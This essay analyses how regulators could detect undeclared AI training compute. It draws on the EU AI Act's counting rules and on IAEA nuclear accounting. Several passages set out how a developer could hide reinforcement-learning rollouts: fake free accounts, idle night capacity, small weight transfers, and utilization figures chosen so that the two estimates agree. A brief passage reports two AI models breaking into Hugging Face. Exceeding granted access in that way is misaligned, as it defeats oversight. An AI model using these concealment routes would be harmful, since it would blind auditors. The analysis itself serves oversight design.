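Revenue alone is a poor guide to how many tokens a company served. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists the May 2026 model at $2.50 per million output tokens and a faster version at $15, so one million dollars could pay for 400 billion output tokens or for 67 billion. Subscriptions make revenue even less informative, because a subscriber who barely uses the product pays as much as one who uses the whole allowance. In September 2026, ChangeRadar's *Cursor* listed a free plan and several with a fixed monthly fee, including one at $200 with about 20 times the usage of the standard paid plan. DeepSeek's real revenue was also well below the theoretical $562,027,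 because its website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and customers got a discount at night.

The auditor should instead ask for the tokens used by each account and check a sample with the customers. To hide rollouts from this check, the developer would need fake accounts, most likely on the free plan. Simulated sessions would look convincing there, because Cursor designs them to resemble real ones as closely as possible. According to Fireworks AI, rollouts also reach the inference servers through the same kind of interface that customers use, with an extra command for updating the weights.

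Training sessions would still differ from customer sessions in some ways. In group-based training, several sessions start from an identical prompt, which rarely happens with customers. Training requests also come from the developer's virtual machines instead of customers' computers, but this clue is weaker for Cursor because its product includes cloud agents that run on the same virtual-machine platform as its training.

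Even with a perfect token count, an auditor would still have to guess how many chips the service needed. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, DeepSeek's 434 billion tokens took 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. Its chips could have performed 1.55 × 10²³ FLOP that day at 16-bit precision, so they ran at about 21% of their maximum. If better software could have served the same customers at 30%, about 13,500 of the 43,500 chip-hours would have been free for rollouts, even though every token in the log belonged to a real customer.

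### Comparing demand with power

Customers make fewer requests at night, so the load on an honestly declared service should rise and fall with their requests. In the trace that Gao and colleagues used to test their system, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. A fleet just large enough for that minute would have 41% of its capacity free on average. Rollouts that fill this capacity keep the chips' power draw high when customers use few tokens.

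Whether an auditor would notice the rollouts depends on how efficiently they run. Suppose the developer has 20,000 serving chips and runs MiMo-sized rollouts only during the eight quietest hours of each day for six days. At the efficiency implied by Xiaomi's costs, the rollouts would occupy 5,100 chips, a quarter of the fleet, and would stand out. At DeepSeek's serving speed, they would need about 170 to 230 chips, or about 1% of the fleet. Ordinary changes in the length of customers' conversations could easily hide a load that small.

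The timing of requests may also help distinguish training from ordinary production traffic. According to a summary of a 2025 talk by Robinson, published by the conference organizer AI Engineer, demand from training arrives in large bursts, unlike production traffic. But a developer that wanted to hide its rollouts could release them gradually and accept slower training.

High load at night can also have innocent causes. Discounts like DeepSeek's encourage customers to run large jobs at night, and a company's load varies less over the day if its customers are around the world. Declared training on borrowed chips would also raise the night load, so the auditor has to subtract it first.

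### Watching for weight transfers

Rollout servers need new weights after every update, while a model that only serves customers can stay the same for weeks, so frequent weight transfers from the training cluster to serving clusters are one of the better signs of hidden rollouts.

The transfers are much smaller than the models. Each update changes most weights so slightly that their rounded values in the chips' memory stay the same, so the developer has to send only the values that change. In an example from Fireworks AI, a full copy is 1,024 GiB and the average set of changes is 20.3 GiB, about 2% as much. *Composer 2 Technical Report* reports changes of only a few gigabytes per update.

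Dzhulgakov says that a step took 5 to 15 minutes, which means 96 to 288 updates a day. At 20.3 GiB per update, each inference cluster would still receive between 2 and 6 terabytes a day. For comparison, all the text that passed through DeepSeek's service in a day, 776 billion tokens including cached ones, would be about 3 terabytes. An auditor could look for large downloads that reach many servers at regular intervals, even if encryption hid their content. Because Cursor sent its updates through ordinary cloud storage, the auditor would have to monitor downloads from that storage as well as direct connections to the training cluster.

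A developer can make the pattern less obvious with larger batches. MiMo-V2.6-Pro completed 30 steps in six days, or one every 4.8 hours, which is almost exactly how often Cursor could deploy a new Composer to its users. At a company that updates its product this often, an auditor couldn't distinguish hidden training from normal updates by timing alone. The auditor would also have to check that customers received each set of weights sent to the servers.

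Small transfers also weaken Scher and Thiergart's proposal to put slow connections between groups of chips. Gao and colleagues needed 89 seconds to send the changes for a 32-billion-parameter model over a link limited to 1 gigabit per second. Sending Fireworks' 20.3 GiB at that speed would take about three minutes, well within one of Composer 2's steps. The groups would still have to be too small to update a large model, but slow connections would not stop the groups from generating that model's rollouts.

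For Composer 2, the evidence was also split between companies. Moonshot confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor had used Kimi through Fireworks' hosted platform for reinforcement learning and inference. An auditor with access only to Cursor's data centres would have seen the updates but not most of the rollouts. Fireworks' records alone would have shown a customer using a lot of inference. With both sets of records, the auditor could match each upload of weights to the rollouts that followed. Fireworks' invoices would also provide a check that Cursor did not control, but auditors will lose that check if SpaceX moves this work onto its own chips.

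## The EU AI Act: what counts as training compute and how exact the figure must be

Whether a customer's session counts as training compute depends partly on the law. The EU AI Act requires companies that offer large AI models in the European Union to estimate how much compute went into training them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to count this compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission's AI Office bases its enforcement of this part of the Act on them.

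### Two thresholds

The Commission considers a model probably "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of general-purpose models have to document the training and publish a summary of the data, among other duties. The threshold is only a guide, so a versatile model trained with less compute could qualify, while a chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not. An earlier draft suggested 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025).

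The second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model above it matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate.

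Training an agent from an existing model will rarely trigger either threshold. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model. If another company modifies the model, it takes on a developer's duties only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took at most 0.5% of the FLOP used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, so a company that downloaded V3 and repeated that training would be far below the one-third limit.

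A model kept in-house can still fall under the Act. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume otherwise. One reason, according to the FAQ, is that using a model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service can count as placing it on the market.

### What the count includes

For the 10²³ test, a developer counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. The count for 10²⁵ is broader and, as a general rule, covers "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The annex mentions neither reinforcement-learning rollouts nor user traffic, so some rows of this table are inferred from its other rules.

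| Compute | Does it count toward 10²⁵? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and all later weight updates | Yes | Stated |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Stated |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the final one | Yes | Stated |
| Generating rollouts, including discarded ones | Yes | Inferred from the rule on synthetic data |
| Running a grader or reference model during training | Probably | Inferred from the general rule |
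| Serving users whose sessions later become training data | Unclear | Arguments on both sides |
| Serving other users | No | Inferred, since it adds nothing to the model |
| Training a reward model, or a teacher model used in distillation | No | Stated |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Stated |
| Evaluations and safety tests that only diagnose the model | No | Stated |
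| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No | Stated |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | Stated |

Developers seldom publish rollouts, so rollouts fit the rule for private synthetic data. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. By the same logic, Xiaomi would have to count the compute used to generate the groups of rollouts it discarded.

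In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reach the same result for rollouts from a different principle, which is to count all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the final model. In doubtful cases, they count computation that either updates the parameters itself or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, as part of a series that the European Commission (2025) credits with informing the guidelines.

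Rollouts meet the second condition. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on it took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the training updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

Whether the compute used for grading counts is less clear. The Commission excludes the compute for training a reward model but does not mention the compute for running one. The general rule suggests that running it counts, because its scores determine how the weights change. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, grading made up 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning.

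The exclusion of experiments matters most for an audit. Experiments are a large part of the 77% to 90% of research compute that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent outside their final runs. If a developer trained an agent and called it an exploratory project, that compute would not appear in the figure for the released model. The developer could then have the undeclared agent write transcripts and train the declared model on them. The developer would have to count the compute used to write the transcripts but not the compute used to train the agent, because the Commission excludes the training of teacher models.

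User sessions are the hardest case. Read literally, the rule on private synthetic data covers the Composer replies that Cursor later used for training. The replies also depend on the model's current state, as Erben and colleagues require. But the Act's explanatory text refers to activities *intended* to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and Cursor would have generated the replies anyway to serve its customers. Counting them would raise the estimate for a month of Composer updates by a third, from 1.4 × 10²³ to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

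### The dispute over synthetic data

Developers can object that nobody can trace the compute behind synthetic data to the final model. Erben and colleagues set out this argument and recommend excluding the compute used to generate reusable data. One training example may be the best of 10 candidates or the best of 100, so the compute behind it can differ tenfold. The data may also come from many models. UltraFeedback, a public set of rated answers, drew on 17, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A developer can also store synthetic data and reuse it for several models, like a collection of human writing, which nobody counts as training compute. If generating data counted, a company that generates its own would report more compute than one that buys the same data.

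The main reply is that the Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The Commission's rule also avoids some of the difficulty by excluding the training of the model that wrote the data. It excludes public synthetic data too, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. For data that a developer generates in-house, it has records of its chip use and needs only an estimate.

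The objection is weak for rollouts, because the model being trained produces them within the same run, usually for a single update. Erben and colleagues include them under their own principle. The objection is stronger for transcripts. Xiaomi trained its 9-billion-parameter model on 77.4 billion tokens of transcripts, which took about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If MiMo-V2.6-Pro wrote them all, generating them took at least another 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would make the total about two and a half times as high. The Commission does not explain how to divide the generation compute among five models trained on the same transcripts. If Xiaomi published the transcripts, that compute would no longer count, even though the same amount had been used.

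### One run, counted both ways

The guidelines describe two methods. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the maximum speed of one chip and U the average utilization. The architecture-based method starts from the model:

C = number of passes × operations per pass

Each training pass consists of a forward and a backward pass. For many language models, the total is about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. The two methods are comparable only if they count operations the same way. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, because chip makers usually do so when they state maximum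 speeds.

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training is a good test because DeepSeek published both the tokens and the chip-hours.

| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Architecture, all parameters | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 35% of the 16-bit maximum | 2.66 million chip-hours | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
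| Hardware, 50% of the 16-bit maximum | 2.66 million chip-hours | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware, 50% of the 8-bit maximum | 2.66 million chip-hours | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

The second row shows a mistake that a developer could easily make from the Commission's wording. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. V3 uses only some of its weights for each token, and Erben and colleagues specify active parameters for such models. A developer who overlooked this would calculate V3's training compute as six times the systemic-risk threshold instead of a third of it.

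The 50% utilization figure comes from the Commission's worked examples, where the Commission assumed it for two models because it had only their chip-hours. The last row is based on a maximum 8-bit throughput of twice the 16-bit maximum. Epoch AI's figure of 23% for the same run is based on a lower 8-bit maximum and is equivalent to 35% of the 16-bit maximum.

A developer may use any method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It also has to document its assumptions. If the true compute is T and the reported figure is E, then T must lie between 0.7E and 1.3E, which means

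T ÷ 1.3 ≤ E ≤ T ÷ 0.7

If V3's true figure is 3.3 × 10²⁴, any reported figure from 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ would be acceptable. The highest acceptable figure is 1.86 times the lowest. At 50% utilization, the 16-bit hardware estimate is almost exactly at the upper limit, and the 8-bit estimate is about twice that limit.

An estimate of reinforcement learning compute can be much less accurate and still comply with the rule. R1-Zero used 101,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran at 50% of their 16-bit maximum, that would be 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 19 times the 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP that its recipe implies if rollouts averaged 6,000 tokens. But the Commission applies the margin to the model's whole training compute, most of which was pre-training. The error of 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP is about 5% of that total, so DeepSeek could have made it and still been within the margin.

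The guidelines can also understate the compute used in long agentic rollouts. A footnote lets developers leave out attention when a model's parameter count is far greater than its context length in tokens divided by 12. For a context of a million tokens, that means far more than about 83,000 parameters, a condition every current language model meets. Yet attention added an estimated 50% to 70% to the compute of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning. Again, the reinforcement learning was such a small part of the total that leaving out attention would not affect whether the model crosses the threshold.

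### Agreement between the methods as a check

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and would use their geometric mean to decide whether a model exceeds the threshold, though an annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean. Across 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the largest difference was a factor of two. A difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence that the developer had broken the rules. The Commission did not require developers to report both estimates, but its AI Office can request the information needed to make them.

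The check is weaker than it looks, because developers often calculate utilization from the architecture:

U = (6 × P × D) ÷ (N × L × H)

Putting this U into the hardware formula gives 6 × P × D again, so the two methods agree whatever the chips were doing. That is why the first and third rows of the table match. Suppose a developer trains its declared model at 40% utilization and uses a quarter of the recorded chip-hours for a secret one. If it assigns all the hours to the declared model and reports 30% utilization, the estimates will still agree exactly. An inspector could object only if 30% seemed too low, but Erben and colleagues put normal utilization for language-model training between 20% and 60%.

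The same range would make an honestly declared reinforcement-learning run look suspicious. For R1-Zero, it gives hardware estimates 8 to 23 times the recipe's figure, most of them above the tenfold limit. The check needs utilization measured separately for rollouts and updates.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two estimates would not expose fraud, since the developer supplies the inputs to both. They suggest a third estimate based on the energy used in training, or data from the cloud company that rented out the chips. Cloud data is more independent, but less so when the cloud company has close ties to the developer. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need help from other governments.

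Identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of big computing clusters and protection for whistleblowers might help find undeclared runs. Another suggestion is to look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This method suits pre-training, where performance rises fairly predictably with compute, but not the small runs that turn a model into an agent. In one example, the research institute AllenAI tuned its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers. The tuning took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

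Their framework would also excuse developers from tracking in detail any operations that together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks. For both R1-Zero and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reinforcement learning used less than 1% as many FLOP as pre-training.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

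According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. It still prefers technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

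The AI Office has limited capacity to investigate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That month, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. If the Office depends on companies to disclose such an incident, it is unlikely to notice an undisclosed training run.

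The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the duty to count training compute. In late August the European Commission's website still listed the guidelines from July 2025. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, and Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10²⁶ so regulators can focus on fewer models.

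### Why the margin is too wide for finding a hidden run

A 30% margin works for a threshold because the regulator only needs to know whether a model is above or below it. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is above the 10²⁵ threshold even with a 30% error. Only models with a true figure between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be misclassified. To correct such errors, the Act allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above it to argue that its model does not pose one.

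In an audit for hidden training, any error in the declared compute changes the unexplained remainder by the same amount. For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, a 30% error would be about 800,000 chip-hours.

| Run that might be hidden | Chip-hours | How many fit into 800,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 8 |
| DeepSWE | 9,216 | 87 |
| Smallest run that noticeably improves an agent | 500 | 1,600 |

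For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, the margin is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 300 times the amount of compute at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. Even a 3% margin would allow V3's declared figure to be off by 80,000 chip-hours, enough for eight runs the size of DeepSWE's.

The auditor would also need a different list of what to count, because a developer can leave experiments, evaluations, reward models and recomputation out of its legal figure even though they all use chip time. Two developers could report the same number of FLOP under the Act, without hiding anything, and have used very different numbers of chip-hours.

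## Nuclear material accounting: choosing between missed violations and false alarms

Some compute will remain unexplained however carefully an auditor counts it, and the auditor has to decide how much to accept. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have faced the same decision for half a century. They check that plants handling plutonium and uranium for power stations haven't diverted any of it to weapons, by comparing records with measurements that never match them exactly.

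### The material balance

At regular intervals, the operator of a nuclear plant draws up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be in the plant, and the closing stock is the amount the operator measures. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should hold 600 kg. If the operator measures 594 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg.

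Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the nuclear counterpart of the unexplained remainder in a compute audit. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that measurement errors keep the MUF from being zero even in a plant that has lost nothing. It can also be negative. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) lists other innocent causes of a nonzero MUF, such as powder that sticks inside equipment and waste that is hard to measure. The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) adds unmeasured losses and mistakes in the records.

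### The alarm rule

A balance combines many measurements, so its total error roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ. In an honest plant the curve is centred on zero. If somebody diverts an amount D, it is centred on D instead. The inspector raises an alarm when

MUF > *k* × σ

Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, give 2 to 3 as the usual range for *k*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, then

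false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*k*)

chance of detection = Φ(D ÷ σ − *k*)

The inspector sets the false-alarm rate by choosing *k*. The chance of detection also depends on how large the diversion is compared with σ. A false-alarm rate of 5% requires a *k* of 1.65, because 95% of the curve lies below that point. For a 95% chance of detection, D ÷ σ − *k* must also equal 1.65, so

D = (1.65 + 1.65) × σ = 3.3σ

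Smaller diversions are less likely to be detected. If the inspector also tests for unexplained gains, *k* must rise to 1.96 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, which raises the detectable diversion to 3.6σ.

| *k* | False-alarm rate | Years between false alarms, with one balance a year | Chance of detecting 2σ | Chance of detecting 3.3σ | Diversion needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
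| 1.65 | 5% | 20 | 64% | 95% | 3.3σ |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 50% | 90% | 3.6σ |
| 3 | 0.13% | 740 | 16% | 62% | 4.6σ |

Raising *k* from 1.65 to 3 nearly eliminates false alarms, but the inspector misses 38% of the diversions that *k* = 1.65 would almost always catch. Reducing both error rates at once requires a smaller σ.

The table assumes the inspector knows σ, but inspectors estimate measurement errors from earlier inspections, and the estimate may be too low. Burr and colleagues consider an inspector who checked ten of the operator's measurements against the inspector's own in each of three earlier inspections. If the errors shared within an inspection are as large as the errors that vary from item to item, a *k* of 1.65 has only a 38% chance of keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. To be 99% sure of that, the inspector needs a *k* of 2.94. If the shared errors are four times as large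 as the others, *k* has to be 4.23. Compute auditors would have a similar problem at first, because they would have few honest training runs to estimate σ from.

### The IAEA's goals

The IAEA's task is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, writes that an expert group proposed numerical goals for the agency in 1977, as guidelines for planning inspections rather than requirements.

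| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The other two goals are a detection probability of 90% to 95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%. Inspectors have a year from the start of a gradual diversion of separated plutonium to detect it.

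The detection times roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA puts this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three weeks for plutonium compounds. Cochran objects that a detection time of one month is longer than both of these, and too short for diplomacy to stop the state.

Critics also disagree about the probabilities. Kuperman and colleagues warn that raising the chance of detection without better measurements produces more false alarms, which interrupt work and may lead operators to ignore alarms or switch off the equipment. Lyman (2005) argues in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that people accepted much more sensitive airport screening after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that plutonium deserves similar caution. The right *k* therefore depends on how much worse a missed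 bomb is than an unnecessary shutdown, which can't be determined by statistics alone.

### Miller's criticism

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plutonium plants. His main example, as Lyman recounts it, was a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The IAEA expected measurement errors of about 1% at such plants. For a plant handling about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, that gives a standard deviation (σ) of about 75 kg. The smallest loss inspectors could detect with 95% probability was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

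Under the alarm rule, a diversion of 8 kg would have had about a 6% chance of causing an alarm, compared with a 5% chance when nothing was diverted. To meet the goal, the plant would have needed a σ of 2.4 kg, or about 0.03% of its throughput.

The agency had acknowledged the gap by adopting a looser goal based on what measurements could achieve. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, wrote in Physics and Society (1990) that this goal was 250 kg for a plant of Rokkasho's size and relied on estimates from the late 1960s. In the mid-1980s the agency decided not to tighten it, arguing that this would penalise operators for adopting better measurements. Lovett thought an error of 0.3% was realistic, which would reduce the detectable loss to about 75 kg, still more than nine significant quantities. The IAEA later dropped the looser goal from its inspection criteria, but in 2001 it still expected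 errors of 1%.

Lovett agreed with Miller that the safeguards in place in 1990 were ineffective, but thought that better methods could make them effective and that most of the remaining obstacles were political. Several replies to Miller depend on whether the 1% error averages out.

### Random and systematic error

The IAEA's manual illustrates the difference between random and systematic errors with a laboratory's analysis of six uranium fuel pellets. The pellets differ slightly, and each analysis has its own small error. These errors are random, so some readings are too high and others too low, and they partly cancel in the total. But if the analytical method always reads high, all six results are too high. For this kind of systematic error, the manual warns, "Merely making more measurements will not help." Some errors fall between the two types, such as a faulty calibration that affects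 every result from one laboratory for a week, then changes when the laboratory recalibrates.

For *n* measurements of equal size, the relative error of their total is

total error² = random error² ÷ *n* + systematic error²

With a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.3%, one measurement has a total error of 1.04%. Taking 100 measurements reduces the total error to 0.32%, but taking 10,000 only reduces it to 0.30%, so measurements after the first hundred improve accuracy very little.

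Miller's figure of 246 kg applies when none of the 1% error averages out over the year. If each week's throughput had an independent error of 1%, the yearly σ would be about 10 kg (75 ÷ √52), and the detectable loss would drop to 34 kg.

A systematic error can also cancel within a balance. If a scale always reads 1% high and the plant holds the same stock at the beginning and end of the year, both measurements are too high by the same amount, and the error disappears when the operator subtracts one from the other. Sandia National Laboratories' formula for σ includes a term for this cancellation.

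In a compute audit, an error in the assumed utilization is systematic. If an auditor assumes 40% for a thousand pre-training jobs that actually ran at 39%, the relative error in the total compute is the same as for one job.

### Frequent balances and slow diversion

Miller suggested drawing up a balance every week. Rokkasho would process about 144 kg of plutonium in that time, so a 1% error would be only 1.4 kg and the detectable loss about 5 kg, if the stock measurements added no error. But Lyman points out that cleaning out and measuring a large plant takes about a week. Operators therefore use near-real-time accountancy, estimating the stock from the volume and concentration of liquid in tanks while the plant keeps running.

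Lovett cites an estimate that this method could detect a loss of 18 kg within a week or 24 kg over a year, even with measurement errors of 1%. The yearly figure is plausible only if most of the error is random.

More frequent balances mainly help detect sudden losses. Suppose a plant draws up 12 monthly balances with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of σ. The inspector can either test every month or add up the year's results and test once. If both methods are set to a false-alarm rate of 5% per year, each monthly test needs a *k* of 2.63.

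| Diversion | Detected by monthly tests | Detected by one yearly test |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ in a single month | 91% | 31% |
| 1σ every month for a year | 47% | 97% |

The yearly test is better for the slow diversion because the losses add up to 12σ while the random errors grow only to 3.5σ. Sandia National Laboratories cites a proof by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech that no way of combining the separate balances detects a slow loss of unknown pattern better than the yearly total. Likewise, combining balances from smaller areas of a plant detects such a loss no better than the plant-wide total, although smaller areas make it easier to locate.

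Because an inspector doesn't know in advance which kind of diversion to expect, Burr and colleagues recommend tests that keep a running score. One of them, Page's test, updates the score P after each balance:

new P = the larger of 0 and (old P + MUF ÷ σ − *a*)

The inspector raises an alarm when the score P exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *a* makes the score fall back toward zero in an honest plant. With an *a* of 0.5, a steady loss of 1σ per month raises the score by 0.5 a month on average, so it reaches a limit of 4 after about eight months. A large *a* with a low limit is better for detecting sudden losses, and a small *a* with a high limit is better for slow ones. An inspector can run both together, choosing the limits by simulation to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

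One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so if the operator measures it too low, the first month's balance shows a false loss and the second month's a false gain. The inspector first has to correct for this.

Testing only once a year also leaves a gap. Burr and colleagues note that a plant could divert half a significant quantity in one year and half in the next, which lowers the chance that either year's test would detect it. A running score carried over from year to year would help, but a diverter could still reduce the chance of detection by taking smaller amounts over a longer period.

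### Process monitoring, seals and cameras

Inspectors can also compare readings from tanks and pipes with a model of how the plant should behave. An unexpected drop in one tank may reveal a loss too small to notice in the yearly balance. Burr and colleagues expect the method to work well for diversion routes the designers have anticipated and for sudden losses in general. But the readings come from the operator, and inspectors have no established way to authenticate them.

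In 2001, the operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, and European inspectors described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. A pipe later leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the plant's accounting staff did not notice a discrepancy for about eight months, until March 2005. Lyman doubts that a system that missed this leak for so long could reliably catch a diversion.

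Seals show whether someone has opened a tank, and cameras can record the movement of spent fuel. Neither depends on measuring plutonium to within 1%, but Kuperman and colleagues consider them a supplement to accounting because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch. Inspectors also can't easily include seals and cameras in the alarm rule, because the chance that either will detect a diversion is hard to calculate.

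Companies may resist closer monitoring because they want to protect their technology. In 2004, inspectors at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found much of the equipment hidden behind walls and coverings, and the inspectors and Brazil took months to agree on access.

The IAEA now looks beyond individual plants and puts more emphasis on the "State as a whole" (IAEA 2022). If it concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may relax accounting at some declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires high confidence in the agency's ability to find hidden plants. For compute, the equivalent would be to accept a larger unexplained remainder at known data centres because inspectors believe they have found all the others.

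### Sixty-nine kilograms at Tokai

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, Japan, shows what resolving a large discrepancy can involve. The plant opened in 1988 and mixed plutonium and uranium oxides to make reactor fuel. Powder soon began to collect in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The operator, PNC, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to build instruments that measured the powder from outside the gloveboxes.

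By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The instruments had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg on a deposit of that size, so even if all the missing plutonium was stuck in the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that somebody had taken 8 kg.

The agency asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the powder and analyse it directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American research and advocacy group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, recovered the powder and installed new equipment. In November 1996, after spending $100 million, PNC announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the plutonium had been in the plant all along, but confirming this took more than two years after the public disclosure, far longer than the one-month goal. The remaining uncertainty was about one significant quantity.

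At the neighbouring reprocessing plant, Japan explained a larger discrepancy mostly by calculation. In January 2003 it reported that 206 kg less plutonium had arrived than estimated from the spent fuel. A few months later it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questions how Japan could be so precise about plutonium in waste that is hard to measure. Unless the missing plutonium is physically recovered, as PNC's was, such an explanation depends on the same uncertain estimates that produced the discrepancy.

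### Where compute differs

Baker and colleagues note that when a finding is ambiguous, the IAEA often has a plant's stock measured again. A compute auditor has no stock to measure, because once a chip-hour has passed, nobody can go back and check what it did. Undeclared work leaves only logs and perhaps saved weights, which the developer can delete or copy elsewhere.

Total compute is easier to measure than total plutonium. An auditor who knows how many chips a data centre has can count the available chip-hours almost exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating how many the declared work needed. But compute has no opening and closing stock, so measurement errors can't cancel between the two as they can for plutonium.

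Idle time makes those estimates harder to check. Inspectors can weigh unused plutonium the following month because it stays in storage, but an unused chip-hour leaves nothing to measure later. Idle time is also often legitimate. If a developer records hidden work as idle time, only evidence collected while the work is running, such as power readings, can disprove the record.

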